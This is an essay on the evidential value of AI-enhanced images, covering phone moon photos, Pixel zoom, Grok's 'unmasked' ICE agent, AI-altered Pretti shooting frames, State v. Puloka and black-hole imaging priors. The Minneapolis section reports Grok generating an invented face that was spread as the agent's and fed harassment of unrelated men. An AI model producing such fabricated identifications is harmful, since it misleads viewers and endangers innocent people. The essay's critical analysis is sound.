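Samsung (2023) explained within days that its Scene Optimizer feature detects the Moon, takes more than ten frames at 25x zoom or higher, and merges them to reduce noise. It then applies a deep-learning "detail enhancement engine". Merging can bring out real detail when the frames differ slightly, but every frame in the test showed the same blurred picture, so the craters must have come from the engine. In a flow chart that The Verge describes, Samsung compares a neural network's output with a high-resolution reference, which suggests that the network learned about craters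 from sharp pictures of the Moon.

PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) quotes the company's denial that it applies "any image overlaying to the photo". The denial can be true, because a network can reproduce a picture without a stored copy, as the recovered portrait of Ann Graham Lotz shows. The Moon should be even easier to memorise, because everyone's photos of it show nearly the same face.

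In a follow-up, the tester pasted a plain grey square onto the blurred Moon, and Android Authority (2023) reports that the phone still added lunar detail. Another test, described in HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?*, placed two blurred Moons side by side, and the phone sharpened only one. Neither Moon had fine detail to record, so the difference depended on which one the software treated as the Moon.

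During the solar eclipse of 12 August 2026, the Xiaomi 17 Ultra automatically switched into "Supermoon Mode" and put a lunar surface on the partly covered Sun in photos, according to Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography*. Digital Camera World's *I can't stop laughing at these failed viral smartphone eclipse photos* reports that one user got ordinary eclipse pictures again after turning the mode off.

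### Zoom past 30x

Samsung's engine handled only the Moon. In August 2025 Google put a diffusion model into the camera of its Pixel 10 Pro, where it works on almost anything far away. The model starts from the enlarged crop instead of pure noise and denoises it in a single step. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* explains that it uses the few shapes and colours in the crop and "fills in the rest of the missing information".

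The phone's long lens magnifies five times, so a 100x picture uses a twentieth of the sensor's width and height. On a 48-megapixel sensor, that leaves 120,000 pixels, roughly 400 by 300. A finished 12-megapixel picture would have 100 pixels for each one the sensor recorded.

Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* says that the newer Pixel 11 Pro, which zooms to 120x, uses generative AI to rebuild the picture with new pixels past 30x. Up to that point, the phone merges a burst of real frames, which differ slightly because the user's hand moves. The model does not alter people, as PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) confirms, because small invented differences matter much more in a face than in brickwork.

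Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) reports that the phone saves the unprocessed picture alongside the enhanced one and records the use of AI in the file. The camera also attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of how a photo was made, according to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*. These labels apply to the whole file, so a viewer can't use them to identify which crater or leaf the model supplied.

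Many owners don't know there is anything to look up. On 27 August 2026 the Earth's shadow covered 96.3 per cent of the Moon, according to AppleInsider's *How to photograph the August 27 lunar eclipse with iPhone Live Photos*. Pixel 11 Pro owners posted remarkably crisp pictures of the eclipse, and *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* (Kellen, 2026) describes the mockery that followed when other people explained how the phone had made them. One person posted a raw and a processed picture of the eclipse from a Pixel 10 Pro, and the two clearly differed.

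### What the Moon looks like and how it looked tonight

These pictures can be accurate because the Moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, and craters that a network learned from earlier photographs are still in the right places. But a picture can be accurate without being sensitive, meaning that it matches its subject but doesn't depend on how the subject looked when the picture was taken.

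Consider a crater 20 kilometres across. The opening of a phone's long lens is only about 5.5 millimetres wide, and light spreads as it passes through an opening. Two points blur into one if the angle between them is smaller than about

1.22 × wavelength / width of the opening = 1.22 × 0.00055 mm / 5.5 mm ≈ 0.00012 radians

At the Moon's distance of 384,400 kilometres, this angle spans about 47 kilometres, so the lens can record the dark plains and the largest craters, but not the shape of this one.

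Suppose a phone draws a certain crater in 95 per cent of its Moon pictures if the Moon has had that crater all along, and in 1 per cent if it never had it. For a child who has never seen a sharp picture of the Moon, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, so the picture is strong evidence that the crater exists. Now suppose an astronomer knows the crater was there last month and wonders whether it is still there tonight. If it had vanished an hour ago, the lens would catch practically the same blur, and the software would add the crater just as often. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the same picture gives the astronomer no evidence that the crater is still there.

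Johnson's *Here's how the Pixel's AI zoom compares to a real 100x lens* compares the Pixel's pictures, including one of the Moon, with those from a long optical zoom. This is a good test of accuracy, but it can't show whether the lens caught the detail. As long as the Moon stays the same, a camera that fills in a crater from earlier pictures will match one that records it. The grey square changes the subject, so it tests sensitivity, or whether the picture changes too.

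The picture still depends partly on the sky. Samsung says that its phones won't properly recognise a Moon behind cloud, or the side of the Moon that never faces us. So if the Moon turned round tonight, the familiar face would probably not appear. A picture of August's eclipse can also be good evidence of how far the Earth's shadow had moved, even if the model drew the craters beside it, because the shadow's edge is far wider than 47 kilometres.

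Small events may not show up in the picture. In January 2019 a meteoroid hit the Moon during an eclipse, and telescopes recorded a brief flash. Software that cleans up bright specks could easily remove a flash like that. The Moon also looks different from one ordinary night to the next, because craters near the line between lunar day and night have long shadows that shrink as the Sun climbs above them. A picture with every crater in the right place would still be wrong about tonight if it showed last year's shadows.

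I think the sensitivity condition is too strict as a requirement for knowledge in this case. It implies that someone who looks at the enhanced picture doesn't know the crater is there tonight, because she would still believe in it if it had vanished. It also rules out knowledge that most people think they have. An astronomer who checks an atlas indoors would still believe in the crater if it had vanished an hour earlier, yet it seems odd to say that she doesn't know it is there. Sensitivity is a better test of whether tonight's picture adds anything to what the viewer knows, and for the small crater it adds nothing that the atlas could not.

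On another view, a belief is knowledge if it is true and comes from a method that usually produces true beliefs. Beliefs based on the enhanced Moon picture do well by this standard, but it is hard to say what the method is. "Looking at an enhanced picture of the Moon" may be very reliable, while "looking at a 120x phone picture" is less so. Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, used the phone for a week in Delhi with very mixed results. Across a large lawn in good light, the camera made the lettering on a stone building readable, but it also gave the window panes a faint pattern they did not have. In a dim room it turned the print on a can into gibberish, and it did no better with a distant road sign in poor light.

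Viewers can tell from gibberish lettering that something has gone wrong, but the window pattern gives them no reason for suspicion because patterned panes are ordinary. A viewer who doesn't know how far away the camera was or how much light there was can't tell whether her picture is more like the lettering or the windows.

Philosophers also commonly hold that a belief isn't knowledge if it is true only by luck. In the standard example, someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She is right, but an hour later she would have been wrong. If the panes in Delhi had happened to match the pattern the model invented, a belief based on the picture would have been true by the same kind of luck. The phone's software, by contrast, draws the Moon's craters in the right places because people photographed them, and the Moon could not easily have lost one since. A viewer's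 belief that a crater is there tonight could not easily have been false, so on this view she may know it is there, even though her belief is insensitive.

The owner's reasons for her belief also matter. One owner may know that the software adds detail and reason that the Moon hardly changes, so the craters must still be where the software draws them. Another may think the lens caught every crater, as many of the people who posted eclipse pictures seem to have done. Both are right about the craters, but the second owner's belief rests on a mistake about where the detail came from. If knowledge can't rest on a mistake of that kind, only the first owner knows the craters are there. The second owner's trust in the lens would also lead her to believe a picture that showed the Moon's surface on the Sun, if that were not so implausible.

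So both owners can learn from the picture what the Moon looks like, but they can only infer how its small craters looked tonight by assuming that the craters haven't changed.

### If every digital photograph is computed

Camera makers can reply that software shapes every digital photograph. Isaac Reynolds, who works on the Pixel camera, told The Verge that generative AI is only another algorithm, with artefacts of its own. He has support in Costello's point that a sensor's charges are not a picture until a camera processes them. If processing is harmless in an ordinary snapshot, it is hard to see why it should disqualify a zoomed one.

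The reply is right that computing is not the problem. Johnson, in *Samsung's Moon photos are fake*, accepts that a lot of phone photography is "fake" by a strict standard, but points out that ordinary processing works only with the data it is given. The Zimbabwe Independent's *Samsung caught faking zoom photos of the Moon* similarly treats fakeness as a matter of degree, measured against the light that reached the sensor. A photographer can change colours and contrast a great deal without departing from that light, but an engine that creates craters departs from it.

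A little probability makes this distinction sharper. Write r for the record that the sensor makes. If the software uses only r and things that tonight's scene does not affect, such as its weights and random noise, then:

P(picture | scene) = sum over all r of P(picture | r) × P(r | scene)

The scene appears only in the last term. If a scene with the crater and one without it would produce the same sensor records with the same probabilities, they will also produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever software is used. Neither ordinary processing nor a diffusion model can add information about tonight's Moon to what the sensor recorded.

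Merging frames leaves a blur where the camera recorded no detail, so a viewer can see that she has learned nothing about the crater there. A diffusion model draws a crater instead. In Abell's terms, the blur depicts only what it carries information about, whereas the sharp version depicts a crater but carries no information about whether that crater was still there when the photo was taken.

The boundary is not clean, though, because software supplies part of every ordinary photograph too. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel (red, green or blue), and software estimates the other two from the neighbouring pixels. Two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore estimates, which assume that colours usually change smoothly. On a finely striped shirt this assumption fails and false colours appear. The estimates are still based on light from the same scene,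 recorded by the same sensor at neighbouring pixels.

Red-eye removal is further along the scale. *A noise-free moon* (Treccani, 2024) places Samsung's Moon in a history of noise removal that includes this correction, which cameras and editing programs have offered since the 1990s. The flash did make the pupils red, but the software paints them dark because pupils normally look that way. Few people would call the result a generated image, perhaps because they already know the subject's pupils are dark and don't need the photograph to find out.

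The hardest cases are those where the sensor recorded some detail, but not enough. The model then combines this weak record with its learned prior, and nobody can tell which of the finished pixels were recorded and which were invented. For the lettering on the building in Delhi, the record was good enough to produce a readable result. PhoneArena's *Pixel 10 Pro Res zoom* describes how a driver could use the zoom to read a parking sign and have the car towed because the phone changed a number.

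Suppose a phone photographs a distant speed sign that reads 80, and the blurred frame is twice as likely to come from an 80 as from a 60. If 60 signs were four times as common as 80 signs in the training data, the odds for 80 are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2. A model that draws in proportion to these odds will produce a crisp 60 two times out of three, even though the blurred frame favoured 80. A driver who opens the unprocessed picture the phone saved will see only a smear and know to walk over and read the sign.

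## The masked agent in Minneapolis: asking AI to reveal a hidden face

On 7 January 2026, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a US federal agency, shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, and once he had gone, viewers couldn't go and look at his face as a driver can with a road sign that a camera blurred. Within hours, many users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to "unmask" him, and it returned a picture of a bare-faced man.

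In *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, Duke traced the picture to news footage in which the masked agent stands in the same spot and makes the same pointing gesture. Duke found no recording of him without the mask. One user who posted a version of the picture said it came from Grok. Another presented it as a picture of the man who had killed Good and asked whether anybody had seen him.

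A name soon began circulating with the face. According to MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, it was unclear where the name came from, and it brought a wave of anger on at least two men who had no link to the shooting. One, who lived in another state, pointed out that he didn't work for ICE and had twenty inches of hair. News organisations had meanwhile identified the agent as someone else.

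The name could not have come from the picture, because somebody has to recognise a face to put a name to it. But a post that shows the name and the picture together suggests that somebody recognised the face, so each seemed to confirm the other.

### How a model fills in a mask

The camera recorded only cloth where the mask covered the face. This kind of mask leaves the eyes and brow visible, so a model asked to remove it has to draw the nose, mouth and chin from patterns it learned in training. One common method starts a diffusion model with pure noise in the hidden area. At every step, the program resets the visible area to the real picture with a matching amount of noise, and the network estimates the noise to remove from the hidden area so that it fits the rest. There is no seam because the model generates the jaw to fit the real eyes and brow, which stay the same.

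The result is a draw from

P(lower face | upper face) = P(upper and lower face together) / P(upper face)

and the model's estimates of these probabilities come from its training data. Suppose that among the men in the training data with a similar brow, half are clean-shaven, 30 per cent have stubble and 20 per cent have beards. If the masked man has a beard, the model will give him one about one time in five. It draws the chin as sharply as the eyes, so a viewer sees no sign that other chins fitted equally well. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR, whose report MPR News carried, that such an enhanced face may be visually clear and still useless for identifying anyone.

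Duke found several versions of the unmasked picture in circulation. Repeating the same request can test whether a model has real information about a hidden face, much as researchers used repetition to look for copied training photographs. If the jaw changes between attempts, the model is filling it in without real information. A jaw that stays the same tells us less, since the model may simply default to that jaw.

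An older program, PULSE, shows the same problem in a simpler form. Released in 2020 by Sachit Menon, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, it turned a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, producing 4,096 pixels for each one it received. Instead of sharpening the small picture, PULSE searched the faces that an image generator could make for one that closely matched it when shrunk.

That June somebody gave it a heavily pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face. This was a good answer by the program's standard because the face, shrunk to the same size as the portrait, gave nearly the same blocks of colour, as many other faces would have. The generator had learned from photographs in which white people were heavily over-represented, so its search was more likely to end at a white face.

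Critics rightly took this as an example of bias, and a more balanced collection of photographs would probably have made PULSE draw white men less often. But it would not have made the program draw Obama, because it would only have changed which of the faces that fit the blocks PULSE was most likely to produce. The people who laughed at the result had recognised Obama in the blocks immediately because they had seen thousands of pictures of him.

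### Twenty-two bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Dretske borrowed from, implies a limit on what any such program can do. It measures information in bits, and one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. Suppose all anyone knows about a masked man is that he is one of 4 million people. Picking him out takes about 22 bits, because halving 4 million 22 times leaves about one (2²² is 4,194,304).

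The frame supplies some of them. If one man in four is in his range of height, that gives 2 bits. His build might give 2 more, and if one man in 64 has eyes and a brow like his, they give 6. That makes 10 bits, provided the features are independent of each other. (They aren't quite, since tall men also tend to be heavier, so the true total would be a little lower.) Ten bits divide the candidates by 1,024:

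4,000,000 / 1,024 ≈ 3,900

About 3,900 men still fit the frame, and it would take 12 more bits to pick out the right one.

Call the man X, the frame Y and the drawing Z. The information that the frame gives about the man is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the number of bits needed to pick him out at the start, here 22, and H(X | Y) is the number still needed after seeing the frame, here 12. The data-processing inequality states that if the drawing depends on the man only through the frame, then

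I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof is short. Someone who has both the frame and the drawing can add up what they learn in either order:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)
I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The last term of the first line is the information the drawing adds for someone who already has the frame. It is zero, because the model computed the drawing from the frame, its weights and random noise, and the weights and noise have nothing to do with which man was there. Since the two lines are equal, I(X; Z) equals I(X; Y) minus the last term of the second line. That term cannot be negative, so the drawing never gives more information about which man was there than the frame does.

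So all 3,900 men remain candidates, whichever program draws the face. A better generator only draws a more convincing jaw. If the men were all equally likely before, picking the one who most resembles the drawing has a 1 in 3,900 chance of being right, the same as picking at random.

The inequality also allows the drawing to contain less information about the agent than the frame does. Many generators redraw the whole picture, which can slightly change the eyes. A person who has only the drawing may then have fewer than 10 bits and search among the wrong men. Most people who saw the unmasked agent on social media probably had only the drawing.

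### When the model already has pictures of the man

The inequality applies only if the drawing depends on the man solely through the frame. That may not be true if the model was trained on photographs of him, because his real chin could influence the drawing through the model's weights. Earlier exposure to the subject also explains how the familiar craters got into the phone pictures of the Moon and how people recognised Obama in a few blocks of colour.

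The model still has to work out from the frame whose chin to draw. Suppose one of the 3,900 men is an actor with thousands of photographs on the web, and the training data contains few pictures of the others. The model may draw the actor's jaw under the visible brow whoever is behind the mask. The picture will be accurate if the masked man is the actor, but if he is any of the others, it will look just as good and wrongly identify a famous man as the agent. Pictures in the training data can therefore help to show what a man looks like once something else has picked him out, but they can't supply the missing 12 bits.

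A chatbot that searches the web has another possible source. If someone had already posted the agent's name and photograph, the chatbot could find the post and draw his real face. The drawing would be only as reliable as the post, and some posts that evening had the wrong name. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that the face Grok made belonged to a different person, so Grok seems to have had no good source of either kind.

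### The enhanced frame on the Senate floor

Briceño's main subject was another Minneapolis shooting. On 24 January federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. In one of the bystanders' videos, the frame showing an important moment is dark and blurred. By the next day a sharp version of that frame was circulating on X. Briceño checked it with Google's detection tool and found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures made or edited with its AI.

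No mask covered the relevant part of this frame, so the camera recorded something everywhere, though very little in places. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the general shapes match the real video. The positions of the bodies therefore carry some information about the scene, as they do in the blurred original. The details do not match. Thompson, in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, laid the two versions over each other and found a kneeling agent with no head or hands, a boot that had become a lump of ice, and a wedding band on another agent's finger.

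Viewers can tell from the missing head that something is wrong, but the ring looks ordinary because many men wear one, and a person trying to identify the agent might well look for a married man. A better generator would have made the picture more misleading by giving the kneeling agent a plausible but invented head.

The most important detail in the enhanced picture was Pretti's right hand. Officials had said that he threatened the agents with a gun, and some people who saw the picture thought it showed one in his hand. Verified footage shows that he was holding a phone and an agent had taken his gun from his belt before the shooting began.

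Senator Dick Durbin used the same picture to argue the opposite. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he showed the Senate "a photo of that scene" and pointed out the camera in Pretti's right hand, with "no gun obvious". He concluded that "the photo tells the story". He was right that Pretti was holding a phone, but the picture was no better evidence of that than the blurred frame, and people on the other side saw a pistol in the same hand.

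Reports disagree about the date of Durbin's speech. Particle's *AI-Manipulated Alex Pretti Image Reaches Senate as MS NOW Edits Coverage* gives 30 January, but the Congressional Record prints the speech under Wednesday 28 January, which settles it. The confusion probably comes from later events. According to The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), Durbin posted a video of the speech on Thursday, and on Friday the 30th his office said that staff had not realised the picture was edited and regretted the mistake.

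Pretti's real face is known, so an AI-enhanced portrait of him can be checked more directly. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) sets his official hospital portrait beside an enhanced copy that the news channel MS NOW broadcast. The copy has broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose. Critics accused the channel of making him more handsome, and the channel replied that it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing it had been edited. The change may have been unintentional, since a model that pulls unusual features towards common ones could shrink a prominent nose even in a photograph that showed it clearly.

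Usually there is no original of that quality for comparison, but part of the picture may show something the viewer already knows. In September 2025 an X user enlarged a grainy photograph of President Trump with an AI tool and asked experts to explain a strange mark on his forehead. PetaPixel quotes the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh, who told people to look at the hat, where the tool had mangled the flag and the letters "USA". A tool that got those details wrong could not be trusted to show the forehead accurately. Correct letters would not have shown that the forehead was accurate, though, because the tool might have supplied them from other pictures of such hats.

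### What courts have decided

The leading American ruling on this kind of enhancement came in 2024, in a case where the defence wanted to use the enhanced video. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges in Washington State over a 2021 shooting that a bystander had filmed for about ten seconds on an iPhone. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* reports his claim that the video would show him trying to calm things down and then firing in self-defence. His lawyers hired a videographer, who ran the blurred recording through Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that enlarges and sharpens video.

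Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* gives a full account of the hearing. The videographer testified that the program added sharpness and smoother edges, but he did not know what videos it had been trained on or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, adding new information and removing some of the original.

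Any method that enlarges a picture 16-fold, including those that forensic analysts approve of, computes about 15 of every 16 pixels on the screen. The simplest, nearest neighbour, repeats each recorded pixel in a block of 16. Anyone can recover the original, so the enlarged picture carries exactly the same information as the frame. Other approved methods blend neighbouring pixels by a published formula, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. Topaz took its new values partly from patterns in other people's videos, and nobody at the hearing could reproduce or explain the process.

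In March 2024 the court excluded the enhanced video. Under the Frye test, which comes from a 1923 case, the relevant scientific community must generally accept a technique. The judge decided that this community consisted of forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and the analysts had not accepted Topaz. The judge also wrote that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and that the risk of confusing the jury outweighed any value it had. The jury saw only the original recording and convicted Puloka, who was sentenced to life without parole.

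A 2024 result that Resch describes bears on the worry about confusion. Regev Cohen and colleagues proved that a restoration program whose pictures look perfectly realistic must have at least twice the unavoidable uncertainty of the task. A single dot can illustrate the doubling, using squared error in place of their measure. Suppose the dot was either white (1) or black (−1), and the blurred frame fits both equally well. A program that prints grey (0) is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. A realistic program has to print white or black. It is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, which is a squared error of 4, so its average squared error is 2. A juror would rather look at the realistic picture, even though it is the worse estimate.

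*Puloka* is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. When Resch wrote about it for the January 2026 issue of Criminal Legal News, no published American decision had approved AI-enhanced video as trial evidence. In practice, the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reports, lawyers increasingly submit real recordings with AI-enhanced sound or pictures, and some judges allow them while others refuse. The same article raises the concern that only some parties can pay for enhancement. If the enhanced version carries no more information than the original, the richer side is mostly paying to be more persuasive.

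An Arizona appeals court has since ruled on a different kind of AI video, made by the family of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a shooting in 2021. In it, a likeness of Pelkey addressed the judge before his killer was sentenced. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reported in October 2026 that the court threw out the killer's ten-year sentence because the video was unreliable. The judges wrote that it came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister" and did not document an event. Although the video did not enhance an existing recording, the judges drew a similar distinction between a record of what happened and a realistic picture of what a person supposes or a program predicts.

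### Could the drawing still be a useful lead?

A defender of enhancement can accept all this and say that the standard for trial evidence is the wrong one to apply. Police act on anonymous tips that no court would accept as proof. Following one up may solve a murder, and if it is wrong, the police lose an afternoon. On this view, an enhanced picture only needs to suggest where to look, and ordinary police work will test the lead.

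In *Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch suggests that defence lawyers should press the same comparison and question the software as courts question an informant's tip, by asking what the claim is based on, how reliable the source is, and whether anything independent has confirmed it. This is practical, but the comparison gives the software too much credit. A tip can help because the caller may know something the police don't, whereas a drawing made from the police's own frame, by a model with no other access to the man, contains nothing about him that the police don't already have.

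The software might make the frame easier to use. As with Abell's colour negative, people can't always read the information that a picture carries. A detective looking at a dark, shaky recording may pick up only 4 of the 10 bits in it, and brightening the picture or combining several frames could help with the other 6. The data-processing inequality allows this, because it limits the information in a picture, not how much of it a person can see. This is a serious argument for enhancing a blurred number plate, but it fails for a masked face, because the frame contains no faint image of the chin to bring out.

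Even with a number plate, a sharp picture is a poor way to present the result. Suppose the blur leaves three characters uncertain, each with two equally likely readings, so that eight plates fit the frame. An enhanced picture shows only one of them. A detective who relies on it will visit the wrong owner seven times out of eight, with no reason to consider the other plates. A program could use the same information to list all eight, which would include the right one if the readings are sound.

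The promise that police work will catch the mistakes also depends on checks that do not start from the drawing. If officers run an invented face through a face recognition system, it can return real men who resemble it. A close match on the jaw would seem to confirm the suspect, but the model invented the jaw, so the match adds no evidence. Face recognition leads to wrongful arrests even when no part of the face is invented. The University of Colorado Boulder cites a Washington Post investigation that found at least eight. Resch describes a New Jersey man whom police arrested after such a search, over a crime in a town the man says he had never visited. The man fought the charges for months before they were dismissed.

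Resch's larger fear is that the software's role will go unrecorded. An officer might write that he "observed" a plate when a program had supplied the characters, and once the police have found the car, nobody asks how they got the number. A judge who approves a search warrant on that basis believes a person read the plate. Topaz Labs posted in March 2024 that it does not recommend its video software for any forensic or legal use.

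In a case like the masked agent's, investigators would do better to narrow the pool of candidates. Suppose they had a list of 500 agents on duty in the city that day, with photographs. The 10 bits in the frame mean that about one man in 1,024 shares the visible features, so the expected number of other agents on the list who share them is 499 / 1,024, or about 0.5. Investigators would need only the original frame and the staff photographs. Adding the jaw Grok generated could only make the comparison worse, because they might reject the right man for having a different chin.

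## A black hole and a tissue slide: generated images tied to measurements

The mask hid the agent's chin completely, so no program could recover it from the video. Scientific instruments often record something about the whole subject but too little to determine a single picture, so a learned prior has to supply the rest. What viewers can learn from the image depends on which of its features the measurements support, and astronomers and pathologists check this in different ways.

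In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, which links radio telescopes around the world, published the first picture of a black hole. It shows a bright ring around a dark centre. The black hole, called M87*, lies in the galaxy M87, about 55 million light-years away. From Earth the ring looks about as wide as an orange on the Moon would.

### What the telescopes recorded

The finest detail that a telescope can separate is roughly the wavelength it receives divided by its own width. The collaboration used radio waves 1.3 millimetres long and telescopes up to 10,700 kilometres apart. When a computer combines the recordings of two telescopes, the distance between them takes the place of the width:

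0.0013 m / 10,700,000 m ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians ≈ 25 microarcseconds

The ring is about 42 microarcseconds across, and a degree contains 3.6 billion microarcseconds, so the telescopes could only just make out its shape.

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some with broad stripes and some with fine ones, running in different directions. At any moment, a pair of telescopes measures the strength of one pattern and its phase, which is where its bright stripes fall. Seven telescopes observed M87 in 2017, making 21 pairs. The pairs measure new patterns as the Earth turns, but they still miss most patterns over a whole night.

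The measurements also contain errors, because moisture in the air above each telescope delays the waves by an unknown amount. If the errors at three telescopes are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the phase that telescopes 1 and 2 measure is the true phase p₁₂ plus e₁ − e₂. Astronomers remove the errors by adding up the phases around the triangle:

(p₁₂ + e₁ − e₂) + (p₂₃ + e₂ − e₃) + (p₃₁ + e₃ − e₁) = p₁₂ + p₂₃ + p₃₁

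Each telescope's error is added once and subtracted once, so the sum depends only on the source. A ratio of measurements from four telescopes similarly cancels errors in signal strength. But this loses some information. Even if all seven telescopes could see M87 at once, their 21 pairs would give 42 numbers, from which astronomers could form only 29 independent combinations free of these errors. The pictures they want contain at least a thousand brightness values, so infinitely many pictures fit a night's measurements, and most of them look like television static.

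### One black hole, four priors

A program needs assumptions about what pictures look like to choose among those that fit the measurements. The collaboration's programs used handwritten rules, such as a preference for smooth pictures. Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024), in *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, instead used diffusion models so that they could change the assumptions by changing the training pictures.

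One model was trained on 45,000 small photographs of everyday things such as aeroplanes and dogs, and another on 160,000 celebrity faces. Two more were trained on black hole pictures that physicists had computed, one on 100,000 frames from detailed simulations of hot gas and the other on 9,070 pictures from a much simpler model in which a black hole looks like a thick crescent.

For each diffusion model, the researchers trained a second network to turn random numbers into candidate pictures of the black hole. At every training step, their program calculated what the telescopes would have recorded if a candidate were accurate, and scored the candidate by how well this matched the real recordings. The diffusion model supplied a second score, which estimated how probable the candidate was based on the kind of pictures the model had learned. The program combined the two scores using Bayes' rule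 and adjusted the network to favour candidates that scored well on both. After 100,000 steps, the researchers drew 128 pictures from the finished network.

All four priors led to a ring, even the two that had learned nothing about black holes. With the face model, the program fitted the recordings by drawing something like an eye. These are the average results for 11 April 2017, the night with the best coverage:

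| Training pictures | Ring diameter (microarcseconds) | Ring width (microarcseconds) | Brightness of centre relative to ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 42.5 | 12.4 | 0.07 |
| Celebrity faces | 44.2 | 13.1 | 0.08 |
| Gas simulations | 42.4 | 9.3 | 0.02 |
| Crescent model | 45.0 | 18.5 | 0.23 |

The ring's diameter and the position of its brightest part match across the four images to within their margins of error, and its lopsidedness roughly matches. But its width doubles from one prior to another, and the brightness of its centre changes more than tenfold. The image based on gas simulations is the most striking, with a thin ring and delicate wisps, but much of that thinness comes from the simulations.

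Suppose an instrument can record only the total brightness of two neighbouring dots, and the total is 10. A model trained on smooth pictures will make the dots 5 and 5, while one trained on pictures with sharp edges may make them 10 and 0. Any model that fits the measurement will give a total of 10, but how it splits that total between the dots comes from its training pictures.

The ring is less certain than that total, because some pictures without a ring also fit the recordings. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the recordings lead to a ring of about this size when combined with any of several very different expectations about pictures. The prior matters more when the recordings are poor. On 10 April, when the telescopes collected the least data, the face model gave an average diameter of 55 microarcseconds with an uncertainty of 16.

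To check whether the method would produce a ring from any source, Feng and colleagues simulated what the telescopes would have recorded from eight sources whose appearance they knew. For a source made of two separate blobs, the model trained on everyday photographs recovered the blobs with a similarity of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The model trained on gas simulations scored only 0.49, because it tends to put a thin ring in the middle whatever the source looks like. The two pictures fitted the simulated recordings almost equally well, so a picture can match the measurements to within the expected noise and still be badly wrong.

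This affects how much each picture of the real black hole should count as evidence. Suppose the model trained on simulations draws a ring 99 per cent of the time when the source is a ring and 90 per cent of the time when it is not. A ring in its picture then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the model trained on everyday photographs draws a ring 95 per cent of the time when the source is a ring and 5 per cent of the time when it is not, the ratio is 19. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same reasoning is why the blurrier picture from the model trained on everyday photographs is better evidence of the ring.

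Even with a prior trained on everyday photographs, a simulated crescent came out slightly square, because the photographs contain many horizontal and vertical edges, from horizons, cars and the legs of standing animals. When the researchers warped the photographs before training, the corner disappeared.

### Errors that priors share

*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) explains that the collaboration had used similar reasoning in 2019. Four teams worked on the same recordings without being allowed to talk to one another. All four found a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, but their rings differed in thickness and brightness, and the collaboration trusted only the features that all four teams found.

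The philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder identify two ways in which such agreement can fail as evidence. A method might produce the expected result whatever the data, as the model trained on simulations nearly did with the two blobs. Or several methods might agree because they share a mistaken assumption. They also discuss an objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Rival models contradict one another, so at most one can be right, and she doubts that agreement among mostly false models supports anything. Drawing on philosophers who treat models as tools, Doboszewski and Elder reply that a model can be good enough for a purpose without being true. The face model fits this reply well. It describes space very badly, but its mistakes are so unlike those of a gas simulation that a shared mistake is unlikely to explain why both led to a ring of the same size.

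Shared assumptions are harder to deal with. Suppose each of four priors has a 10 per cent chance of producing a false ring. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four do so is 1 in 10,000. But if an assumption they all share has a 5 per cent chance of forcing a false ring, the chance that they all produce one is at least 5 per cent, however many priors with that assumption the researchers try.

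The training pictures for all four priors showed a compact object in the middle of a square 128 microarcseconds wide, so the priors shared that assumption. Critics had already argued that such limits can affect the resulting image. One group re-analysed the 2017 data and reported that a single elongated bright spot fitted better than a ring when they allowed a region more than about 120 microarcseconds across.

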